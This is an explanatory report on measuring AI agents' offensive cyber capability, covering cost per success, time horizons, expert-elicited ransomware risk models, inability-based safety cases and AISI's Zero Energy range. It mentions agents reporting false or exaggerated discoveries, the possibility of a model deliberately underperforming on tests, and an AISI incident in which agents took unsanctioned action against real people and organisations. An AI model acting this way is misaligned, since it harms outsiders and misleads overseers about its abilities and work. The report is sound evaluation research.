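| Elapsed time | Judging whether an attack can finish before defenders react | An attacker can run many attempts at once |
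| Tokens | Comparing runs of the same model over time | A token costs more on some models than on others |
| Money | Comparing an attack with an attacker's budget | Prices change, and most studies count only computing |
| Attempts per success | Judging an attack that has to work within a few tries | A failed attempt may cost anything from cents to hundreds of dollars |

Running a hundred attempts in parallel costs as much as running them one after another, but may take only as long as a single attempt. If a defender needs a day to install a patch, the attacker's speed could matter more than how much the attack costs.

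### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* combines money and attempts in a single measure:

expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

If an attempt costs $1 and works 1% of the time, a success costs $100 on average. Many attackers could afford that, although a 1% success rate sounds harmless. Irregular gives two real results:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per success |
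|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move between machines and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful attempts cost less because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts often continue until they hit the limit. Quoting only the $7.15 cost of a successful run in the second challenge would understate the real cost by a factor of 135.

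An attacker's actual cost can also be far from the average, because success depends partly on luck. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who pays for 100 attempts still has a 37% chance of getting nothing, and needs about 300 attempts to be 95% sure of a success. The estimates can be unreliable when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't give the number of attempts, but a rate of 4.16% would fit one success in 24. In that case the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from $190 to $38,000.

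If no attempt succeeds, there is no cost per success to report. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluators spent before they gave up, since failing after $10,000 of attempts is very different from giving up after $2. It also suggests publishing token counts, because a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

### Ten websites with known flaws

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* measured the cost per success, counting failed attempts, on ten imitation websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine. Six of these cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run.

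The agents did worse without a set starting point. When the researchers gave them the domain that hosted all the sites and told them to look for flaws anywhere, they no longer found all nine flags, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from site to site and seldom followed a promising lead far enough. In attack-graph terms, agents in the narrower test started with the first part of the path already chosen.

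Even the broader test guaranteed there was something to find. Suppose one real site in a hundred has such a flaw and an agent spends $2 on each site before giving up. An attacker would then spend about $200 on sites without the flaw for every site that had it, many times the cost of the attack itself. Wiz Research and Irregular accept that large-scale scanning needs a separate calculation. They also leave out the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone who supervises it.

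The flags also helped by showing the agents when they had succeeded. Without them, the researchers found, agents reported false discoveries and exaggerated minor ones, and somebody would have to be paid to check these reports. A low price per attempt was worth very little under those conditions. In a real investigation, an agent worked for about an hour and made about 500 tool calls on the few web addresses it had been given, but found nothing. A human investigator searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes.

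### How much should an evaluator spend?

Cost per success depends on the limit at which the evaluator stops each attempt. A very low limit makes each success expensive because almost no attempt has time to succeed, while a very high one lets the agent keep spending on attempts that went wrong long ago. On difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first fell and then rose as the limit increased, and they suggest looking for the limit that minimizes it. Even with a generous limit of 50 million tokens, an AISI attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

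Raising the spending limit per attempt can let an agent solve more tasks but increase the average cost of each solved task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. With up to $0.80 per attempt, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the tasks at $1.03 per solved task. With up to $2.10, it solved 86.4% at $1.45. The additional tasks cost about $4.60 each, well above either average. An attacker who needs one particular exploit may have to pay this higher price, or more.

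Refusals can distort cost figures. Kassianik and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and had a success rate of only 9.4%, yet it had the lowest cost per solved task in the comparison, at $0.42. A refusal costs almost nothing, so the average came mainly from the few attempts the model didn't refuse. An attacker couldn't necessarily solve the rest of the benchmark at that price.

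### What a small budget can buy in preparation

An attacker can also spend money on improving the agent. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker started with a freely available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and could use no outside help or stronger model. The researchers compared five ways to spend the budget:

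- trying a task again from the beginning
- allowing more turns in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the agent's way of working

The original agent solved 58% of 36 tasks from a competition for high school students on a single attempt. Rewriting the agent's instructions was the best use of the budget. It raised the share solved to over 81% and needed only one extra call to the model after each failure.

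Part of the gain comes from having more than one try. The researchers use a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 75%, although it hasn't become any more skilled.

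Whether an attacker can use those extra tries depends on the target. Wei and colleagues call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can return it to its starting condition, as with a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, so the attacker has to practise elsewhere and then get the attack right the first time. The two options suited to stateful environments, retraining the model and redesigning the agent, need a set of practice tasks and a lot of computing, and they produced smaller gains on a small budget. The 40% improvement therefore applies mainly to work an attacker can do in private, such as developing an exploit.

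### Human working time as a price

Another approach asks how long the work would take a person. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, borrowed a method from METR, a research organisation that had applied it to software tasks. The method fits a curve to each model's results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the difficulty of the task and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. Task length is used as a measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where *β* equals *θ*.

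Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes and that horizons were doubling about every five months, using five sets of tasks that ranged in length from half a second to 25 hours. The evidence was rough because AI helped to estimate most of the task lengths, each model had one attempt per task, and agents could make at most 25 tool calls.

Later figures are far higher. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of two million tokens, and found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Using an 80% success threshold, AISI estimated in February 2026 that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above that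 trend.

Multiplying a horizon by a wage gives a rough value for the labour an agent could replace. An average American penetration tester, who is paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses, earns about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour, so a three-hour task is worth $180. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so it is cheaper than the tester if each attempt costs less than $90. At the $500,000 salary in Google DeepMind's survey, the same task would be worth about $720, so the estimate depends heavily on whose time the agent saves.

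*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared the hourly costs of AI agents and human testers. One version of its agent, ARTEMIS, cost $18.21 an hour and another cost $59, about as much as the average tester, although the two versions found similar numbers of flaws. Hourly rates don't show how much an attacker pays for results, because an hour of the agent's work may produce more or less than an hour of a person's.

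### What the computing bill leaves out

Most of these figures cover only computing. An attacker may first have to build the agent's software, buy access to other machines to attack from, and learn about the target. This preparation costs the same whether the attacker then goes after one company or a thousand. If it costs $50,000 and each success takes $200 of computing, a single success costs $50,200, while a thousand successes cost $250 each. Low computing costs are therefore most useful to attackers who have many targets, or who get their software free because someone has published it.

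Detection affects attackers in a similarly uneven way. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, so a success costs $200. Now suppose that each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting into this particular company is

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 21%.

More money won't raise the attacker's chance of success, because the attacker runs out of attempts before running out of funds. An attacker who can move on to the next similar company still pays an average of $200 per success and sets off about four alarms for each one. Cost per success is the same for both attackers, so Irregular recommends it for criminals who attack many systems and can tolerate failure. When a state group wants one well-guarded target, Irregular recommends looking at the chance of success within a few attempts.

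## Can results on single steps be combined into an estimate of risk?

The cost per success describes one kind of attack on one kind of target. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs a broader estimate of the harm attackers would do with it, which no test measures directly. Some researchers have split an attack into steps, asked experts how a model's test results would change the odds of success at each step, and multiplied the answers.

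### One step and five puzzles

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate risk for a single step of an attack. In its scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into one of America's largest companies, installs malware and steals data or money. The researchers asked only about the malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of creating and deploying it without AI.

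Cybersecurity experts looked at five capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest a model could solve, then estimated the chance that a group using this model would succeed with its malware. They had 15 minutes per task, including a discussion, and could revise their answers after the discussion.

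The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that disagreed. One group thought a model able to solve the puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought real malware development was too messy for success on isolated puzzles to matter much. On the second task, which took the fastest humans 42 minutes, the final estimates were all between 35% and 45% in the first group and all 27% or 28% in the second.

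Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. But a larger sample wouldn't necessarily settle the experts' disagreement over how success on a puzzle carries over to a crime. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't help with this, and asked for studies that compare what attackers achieve with and without AI.

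### From one step to a yearly loss

Later in 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled whole attacks. For each scenario they calculated

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Because the factors multiply, raising one probability from 25% to 35% raises the expected loss by 40% if nothing else changes.

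The nine scenarios cover five levels of attacker, on a scale from RAND:

| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing that leads to altered invoices |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought logins; phishing for logins to sell |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
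| Leading state institution | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company; sabotage of a larger one |
| Top-priority unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

The researchers first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted access to a model. They left out safeguards that might block the attackers and any new defences that companies might adopt in response.

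### Why not use an attack tree?

Murray and colleagues considered building an attack tree for a typical network and rejected the idea for three reasons. A single network can't represent how AI's effects would vary across networks. Data on attacks against any particular setup are scarce. And a full tree might need more expert estimates than anyone could collect, especially if the experts also had to say how the steps depend on each other.

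They used the 14 ATT&CK tactics that existed at the time instead. Nobody publishes statistics on companies that store a database password on a staff laptop, but surveys report how often ransomware gangs get in through software flaws. This is a sensible trade-off for estimating losses across thousands of companies. The first objection is weaker than the other two, though, because it applies only to using one network, and MHBench has 40. Estimating every step in 40 networks would make the third problem much worse.

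A model built from tactics no longer contains the attacker's possible routes. In the fictional company, the attacker can enter through the web server or the laptop, and cheaper server exploits don't lower the attacker's costs while the laptop remains the cheaper way in. A tactic model puts both entrances under "initial access" with one probability, so the expert has to work out mentally how often attackers would switch between them. The expert also gives a single probability for "lateral movement", even though an attacker may move between machines five times, with the later moves easier than the first. A company also can't use the model to find out which repair would cut off an attack.

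### Combining tactics and techniques

An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model succeeds. The researchers divide a tactic into techniques where doing so matters, and combine the techniques with AND, OR or CHOICE. AND works as it does in an attack tree. OR and CHOICE cover the two meanings of an attack tree's OR node. The attacker can try every technique under OR but only one under CHOICE.

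The whole model is a Bayesian network, like the Bayesian attack graphs described earlier, but its nodes are tactics and quantities instead of conditions on particular machines. The model's benchmark result, *B*, is at the top and affects the factors below it. If *s*ᵢ means that tactic *i* succeeds, then

*P*(attack succeeds) = *P*(*s*₁ | *B*) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁, *B*).

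Each term is the chance of succeeding at one tactic after succeeding at the one before.

### Turning a benchmark score into a capability level

The benchmark result for each factor comes from either Cybench or BountyBench, which is based on real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Murray and colleagues use BountyBench for the number of attackers, their attempts and the early tactics, and Cybench for lateral movement, the final damage and the ransom negotiation. Some of these links are weak. For example, they admit that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations, and they chose Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a criminal could encrypt the victim's files.

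The experts again had to say what attackers could do with a model if a given task were the hardest it could solve. The prompt for simulated experts in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) states that the model will make errors or fail on anything harder. Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best result available for BountyBench came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. The model had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

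### People and simulated experts

Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. This scenario alone required each expert to give 50 estimates, with explanations, in each of two rounds with a discussion in between. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence, to produce estimates for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

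On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes expected a more capable model to help attackers less, which makes no sense if it can do everything the weaker one can. But one human expert's estimate for an attacker with AI was a third of the figure for an attacker without it, and another gave the same answer for every capability level.

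The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. They were all the same model with different descriptions, so their agreement is poor evidence that they were right.

### The small-business ransomware model

The attackers in this scenario are gangs of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal group. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws in internet-facing software, copy the data, encrypt the files and demand money.

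Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs by assuming that ransomware groups have 700 affiliates and that 200 of these are gangs of this kind. They then assume that 40% of the 200 target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those that do both get in through software flaws. This leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

They estimate the number of attempts a year in three ways. The gang's working time would allow about 150, figures on past successes suggest 350, and the income needed to keep the gang together suggests 400. They settle on 200. Both higher estimates rely on the assumption that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, so they aren't independent of the success probability that the model later multiplies by the number of attempts.

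The table gives the most likely value of each factor without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with an AI at the top level for both benchmarks. The last two columns come from the simulated experts.

| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | Top benchmark level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 61% | 60% |
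| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other tactics combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **Chance that the attack succeeds** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** | **13.2%** |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

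The other four tactics (discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration) each already had at least an 85% chance of success, so the researchers didn't ask how AI would change them, and the table keeps their original values. Reconnaissance and preparation count as certain to succeed.

Without AI, 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% success rate, would carry out 128 successful attacks a year. An average attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000 in ransom. The researchers round the total to $800,000, which gives a loss of $102 million a year. As a check, they calculate that each gang would collect about $2.1 million, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they find plausible.

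### What the simulation adds

Multiplying the most likely values hides how uncertain they are. The experts also gave a highest and lowest plausible value for each factor, and the researchers turned these answers into probability curves. Their program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies them. Repeating this 100,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation) gives a distribution of possible yearly losses. Each run uses only one expert's values so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with those of more optimistic experts.

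The simulation's most likely loss with the AI of late 2025, $103 million, isn't comparable to the $102 million figure without AI. The $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, which can be far below the product of its factors' peaks. Multiplying the values in the table, as was done for the $102 million, gives about $246 million with the AI of late 2025 and $555 million at the top benchmark level.

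The simulated losses with the AI of late 2025 range from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200. The apparent effect of AI is much smaller, a little more than a doubling. Much of the uncertainty, such as how many gangs exist, affects the estimates both with and without AI, so their ratio should be more reliable than either estimate.

### What the nine models found

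AI from late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur phishing scenario. At the top benchmark level, total risk was again significantly higher. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four main factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

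The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. However, part of the fall seems to be a statistical side effect. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers an average even if the best guess stays the same. The researchers calculate the average of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. With values of 1, 10 and 100, this is 23.5, but lowering the highest value to 40 reduces it to 13.5. The same effect may have hidden some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios.

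In their summary, the researchers name execution, impact and initial access as the tactics with the most uplift. Their detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. The ranking varied widely between scenarios, and in some of them initial access became less likely to succeed. Tactics that already had a success probability of 85% or more were unlikely to appear on the list because nobody estimated their uplift.

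Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They consider the models useful for comparing risks and setting priorities, and they argue that publishing numbers lets critics see where they disagree. In the ransomware model, for example, anyone who doubts the 10 gangs or the 50% for execution can change the figure and recalculate. The comparisons deserve more caution, because the results for two of the nine scenarios may be in the wrong direction for purely statistical reasons.

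### Does every tactic have to succeed?

The researchers' rule is to include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack, but several tactics in the ransomware model don't meet this rule. For example, if the gang fails to copy the data out, it can still encrypt the files. The researchers write in their notes that the gang would then be "left with just encryption", which is less profitable but still does harm.

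According to the published probabilities, the gang reaches the point where it can steal or encrypt data in about 10.4% of attempts. From there, stealing data succeeds 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 77% of the time and encryption 80% of the time. Requiring both gives the published 6.4%. If either one is enough and the two are independent, about 10% of attempts do serious damage, which is more than one and a half times as many. The scenario is defined as an attack that does both, so 6.4% is the right figure for that scenario, but it leaves out attacks that achieve only one and still cost the victim money.

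Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real tactics can partly succeed, and that an attacker may use a tactic that helps but isn't essential. Multiplying probabilities doesn't account for either possibility.

### Do benchmarks explain why steps succeed together?

An attacker who succeeds at one step is often more likely to succeed at the next. Murray and colleagues suggest that the benchmark score accounts for part of this connection, because a capable model improves the odds at several steps at once. The score can't account for the part of the connection that is due to the target.

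Suppose half of all companies are well defended and half are poorly defended. An attack takes eight steps, each of which works 30% of the time against the first group and 90% of the time against the second. The attack succeeds against 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the poorly defended companies and almost none of the well-defended ones, or about 22% of all companies. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps, which are 60% each, gives 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% and understates the risk by a factor of 13.

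The formula avoids this error if the experts give the right conditional probabilities. An attacker who has completed four steps is almost certainly inside a poorly defended company, so the estimate for the fifth should be close to 90%. The researchers sometimes reason this way, for example when they assume that an attacker moving between machines has already gained higher privileges. But they cite the same survey figure, that about half of companies have advanced detection software, for execution, discovery and lateral movement. The share with working detection software should be lower among companies where the attacker has already run malicious code without being stopped.

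Conditioning on only the previous tactic is a further shortcut. It is valid if success at one tactic guarantees success at all the earlier ones and nothing else about those earlier steps affects what comes next. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), which is about training agents, not cyberattacks, relies on a similar assumption and notes that it is only approximate when resources carry over or time is limited. Both conditions apply to an agent on an attack path. An agent that uses most of its token budget on the web server has less left for the database, and if it sets off an alarm on the way in, it may face an alert defender later. These effects make later steps harder, so multiplying separately measured success rates can also overstate an agent's chances.

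Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show that multiplying scores on single steps can overestimate success on a whole attack. The model's perfect scores on separate network attack tasks give a predicted success rate of 100%, but it failed in 41% of its attempts at whole scenarios. The scenarios may contain harder steps than the separate tasks, but they also require planning and recovery from mistakes, which scores on single steps don't measure.

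### When the benchmark runs out

Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks that the best models hadn't yet mastered, so that the mapping would also cover future systems. In late 2025, they placed the best AI at the fifth of ten Cybench levels because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 55%. In Kassianik and colleagues' 2026 tests, the inexpensive DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of Cybench's tasks on the larger budget. By the same method, that would put it between the seventh and ninth levels, which were meant for future systems. The exact level depends on how one counts tasks that the test left out.

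For the factors that depend on Cybench, the right column is therefore at or near the last one. The estimates stop rising there, so two models that both solve the hardest task get the same lateral movement estimate, even if one is far better at complete attacks, as GPT-6 Astra is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The top estimates also assume a model that fails at anything harder than the benchmark, so for stronger models they are better read as a minimum. Even that minimum may be too high, because the tasks are public and a model may have seen solutions during training, in which case a perfect score would overstate its skill.

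Replacing the benchmark means collecting the estimates again, because the experts judged particular tasks rather than a general level of ability. A human panel takes weeks or months to do this for a single scenario. The figures without AI are also hard to update, because they are based on crime data from before attackers used AI widely, and newer data will increasingly include attacks that used AI.

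### Arguing from failure

Developers can also reason in the opposite direction, from a model's failures to the claim that it is safe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out this inability argument in detail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs has four stages:

1. **Objective.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
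2. **Risk models.** The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and concentrates on the easiest ones that would still cause serious harm. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses tests that stand for the skills each attack needs. To show that the model can't help a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, these might be two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
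4. **Evaluation.** The results show that a non-expert using the model still performs worse than a cybersecurity apprentice.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a shorter version, and adds that such an argument might not be sufficient or sound.

Arguing from failure is mathematically simpler than estimating risk because the chance of completing an attack can't exceed the chance of completing its hardest necessary step, however the steps depend on each other. If an agent can find the fictional company's password at most 5% of the time, it can read the database by that method at most 5% of the time, and there is no need to multiply the steps' probabilities. But this limit applies to the whole attack only if every route includes the step and no one else can do it for the agent. A route that avoids the step needs its own evidence of failure. A person who already knows where passwords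 are usually stored could also remove the bottleneck by telling the agent, which is why Goemans and colleagues also recommend experiments in which people use the model.

Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly on. Skills that look harmless separately might be dangerous together. Evaluators might not bring out the model's full abilities, for instance because a state attacker has better training data. A low token limit, like the ones that would have hidden every complete attack on The Last Ones, has the same effect. A model might also deliberately underperform. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024, and suggested training the model on successful examples to bring out hidden abilities.

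They don't claim that tests can show a model is incapable of new kinds of attack. For these, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Such a plan can't work for a model that people have already downloaded.

Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold because they think linking test results to a numerical risk would suggest a precision that nobody can yet provide. Murray and colleagues disagree, arguing that without a number, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether it is enough. The 200-fold range in the ransomware model supports the concern about precision, but it doesn't provide another way to compare safeguards.

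### How much do repeated failures prove?

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a result from Phuong and colleagues' 2024 tests of whether models could spread by themselves. Two early Gemini models attempted each of the four milestones in one task ten times, starting from a prepared position, and failed every time. From these failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task.

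Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a much weaker result. The same kind of calculation, starting with every success rate equally likely, gives an upper limit of about 1 in 12. Most of the difference comes from treating the four milestones as independent, which puts the average chance of passing all four at 1 in 16 before the model has attempted anything.

Prepared positions may also differ from the ones an agent would reach by itself. An agent that gets to the third milestone unaided may have found tools or information along the way that the evaluators didn't provide. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. In a safety argument, underestimating an agent's success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

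After RAND's experiment with Claude Code, developers of the strongest models can no longer cite failure on easy tests as evidence that a model can't do harm. Goemans and colleagues name two other kinds of argument for a model that is capable of harm: that safeguards prevent it from doing harm, or that it reliably won't, even when it could. Tests of attack steps don't provide the evidence about safeguards or the model's behaviour that these arguments need.

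## What happens when an agent finds a path that nobody drew?

Multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps, or arguing from an agent's failure at the hardest step, works only if someone has listed the routes an attacker could take. In December 2026, AISI published results from a network in which it had planted no route and had tried to leave none open. Two OpenAI models still broke in on every run they finished.

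### The Zero Energy range

AISI built The Last Ones around a path of 32 steps. Its newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the company's corporate, management and research sides each have a separate system of Windows accounts and machines. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and have security software that works automatically.

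AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also calls the network "threat-modelled", which means that people worked out beforehand how someone might attack it. Attack trees are a common tool for this. The range is therefore a good test of whether an agent can find a route that experienced analysts missed.

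Each agent started on a Linux machine connected to the network, without a login for any of the three account systems. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research side's Windows machines and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
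| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have cut off at least half of its successes.

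Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 100%. But all the runs attacked the same network, so they are good evidence of how reliably the model can break into that network and much weaker evidence of how many others it could break into.

AISI reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold out much longer.

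The result also bears on OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The second condition specifies a goal and a kind of target but no path, so a test built on a list of steps couldn't show whether a model meets it. Constantin reports that AISI says the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

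### How well defended was the network?

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

There was also no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion, only security software running by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so a team that noticed the agent and shut it out within five hours would have stopped all twelve. The test can't show whether a real team would have noticed it.

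Zorz lists several other limits from AISI's technical report. AISI had turned off several Windows protections, including one that guards login details, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The software also lacked the newest patches. The network was small, used no cloud services, and had no real users or old systems. The lack of users and old systems can make the range harder to attack than a real company, because real staff can be tricked and old systems are often the weakest.

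The most awkward limitation is a mistake in the router's settings that let the agents reach protected internal machines directly. AISI had meant them to take over an outward-facing machine first, so if an agent used this shortcut, its success doesn't show that it could have broken through the outer layer.

Yet the mistake also opened the kind of route that AISI built the range to test for. It went unnoticed through five months of design and review. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and in the Singapore exercise AEGIS found firewall rules looser than the organisers had intended. A program like MulVAL could catch the router error only if somebody gave it the connections the router actually allowed, rather than those in the design, and a rule for how an attacker could use them.

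AISI thinks the models might do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering them. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Checking the goal without knowing the path

An evaluator can score Zero Energy, like FrontierCyber, by its goal, without a list of steps. But success and failure are then no longer equally strong evidence.

When an agent fails to find a route, there may have been none to find. An agent that fails on The Last Ones has missed a route that AISI knows is there. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, taken alone, could have meant that the network was secure. Only the Astra models' successes rule this out, because they prove that a route exists. Irregular has the same difficulty with FrontierCyber. GPT-6 Astra left 140 of the 226 challenges unsolved, and the score doesn't show how many of those anyone could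 solve.

Checking whether the agent reached the goal also leaves out everything else it did. In July 2026, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, giving the agents access to the open internet and disabling some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An attack graph of the challenge would have had no nodes for these outsiders, so an evaluator who only compared the agent's actions with the graph could have overlooked the unsanctioned ones. AISI's security team discovered the problem through unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

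### Progress that a list of steps misses

Suppose AISI had scored Zero Energy with a list of steps that began with "take over an outward-facing machine". An agent that used the router error would have skipped this step and lost a point, even though it was closer to the goal than an agent that had earned the point.

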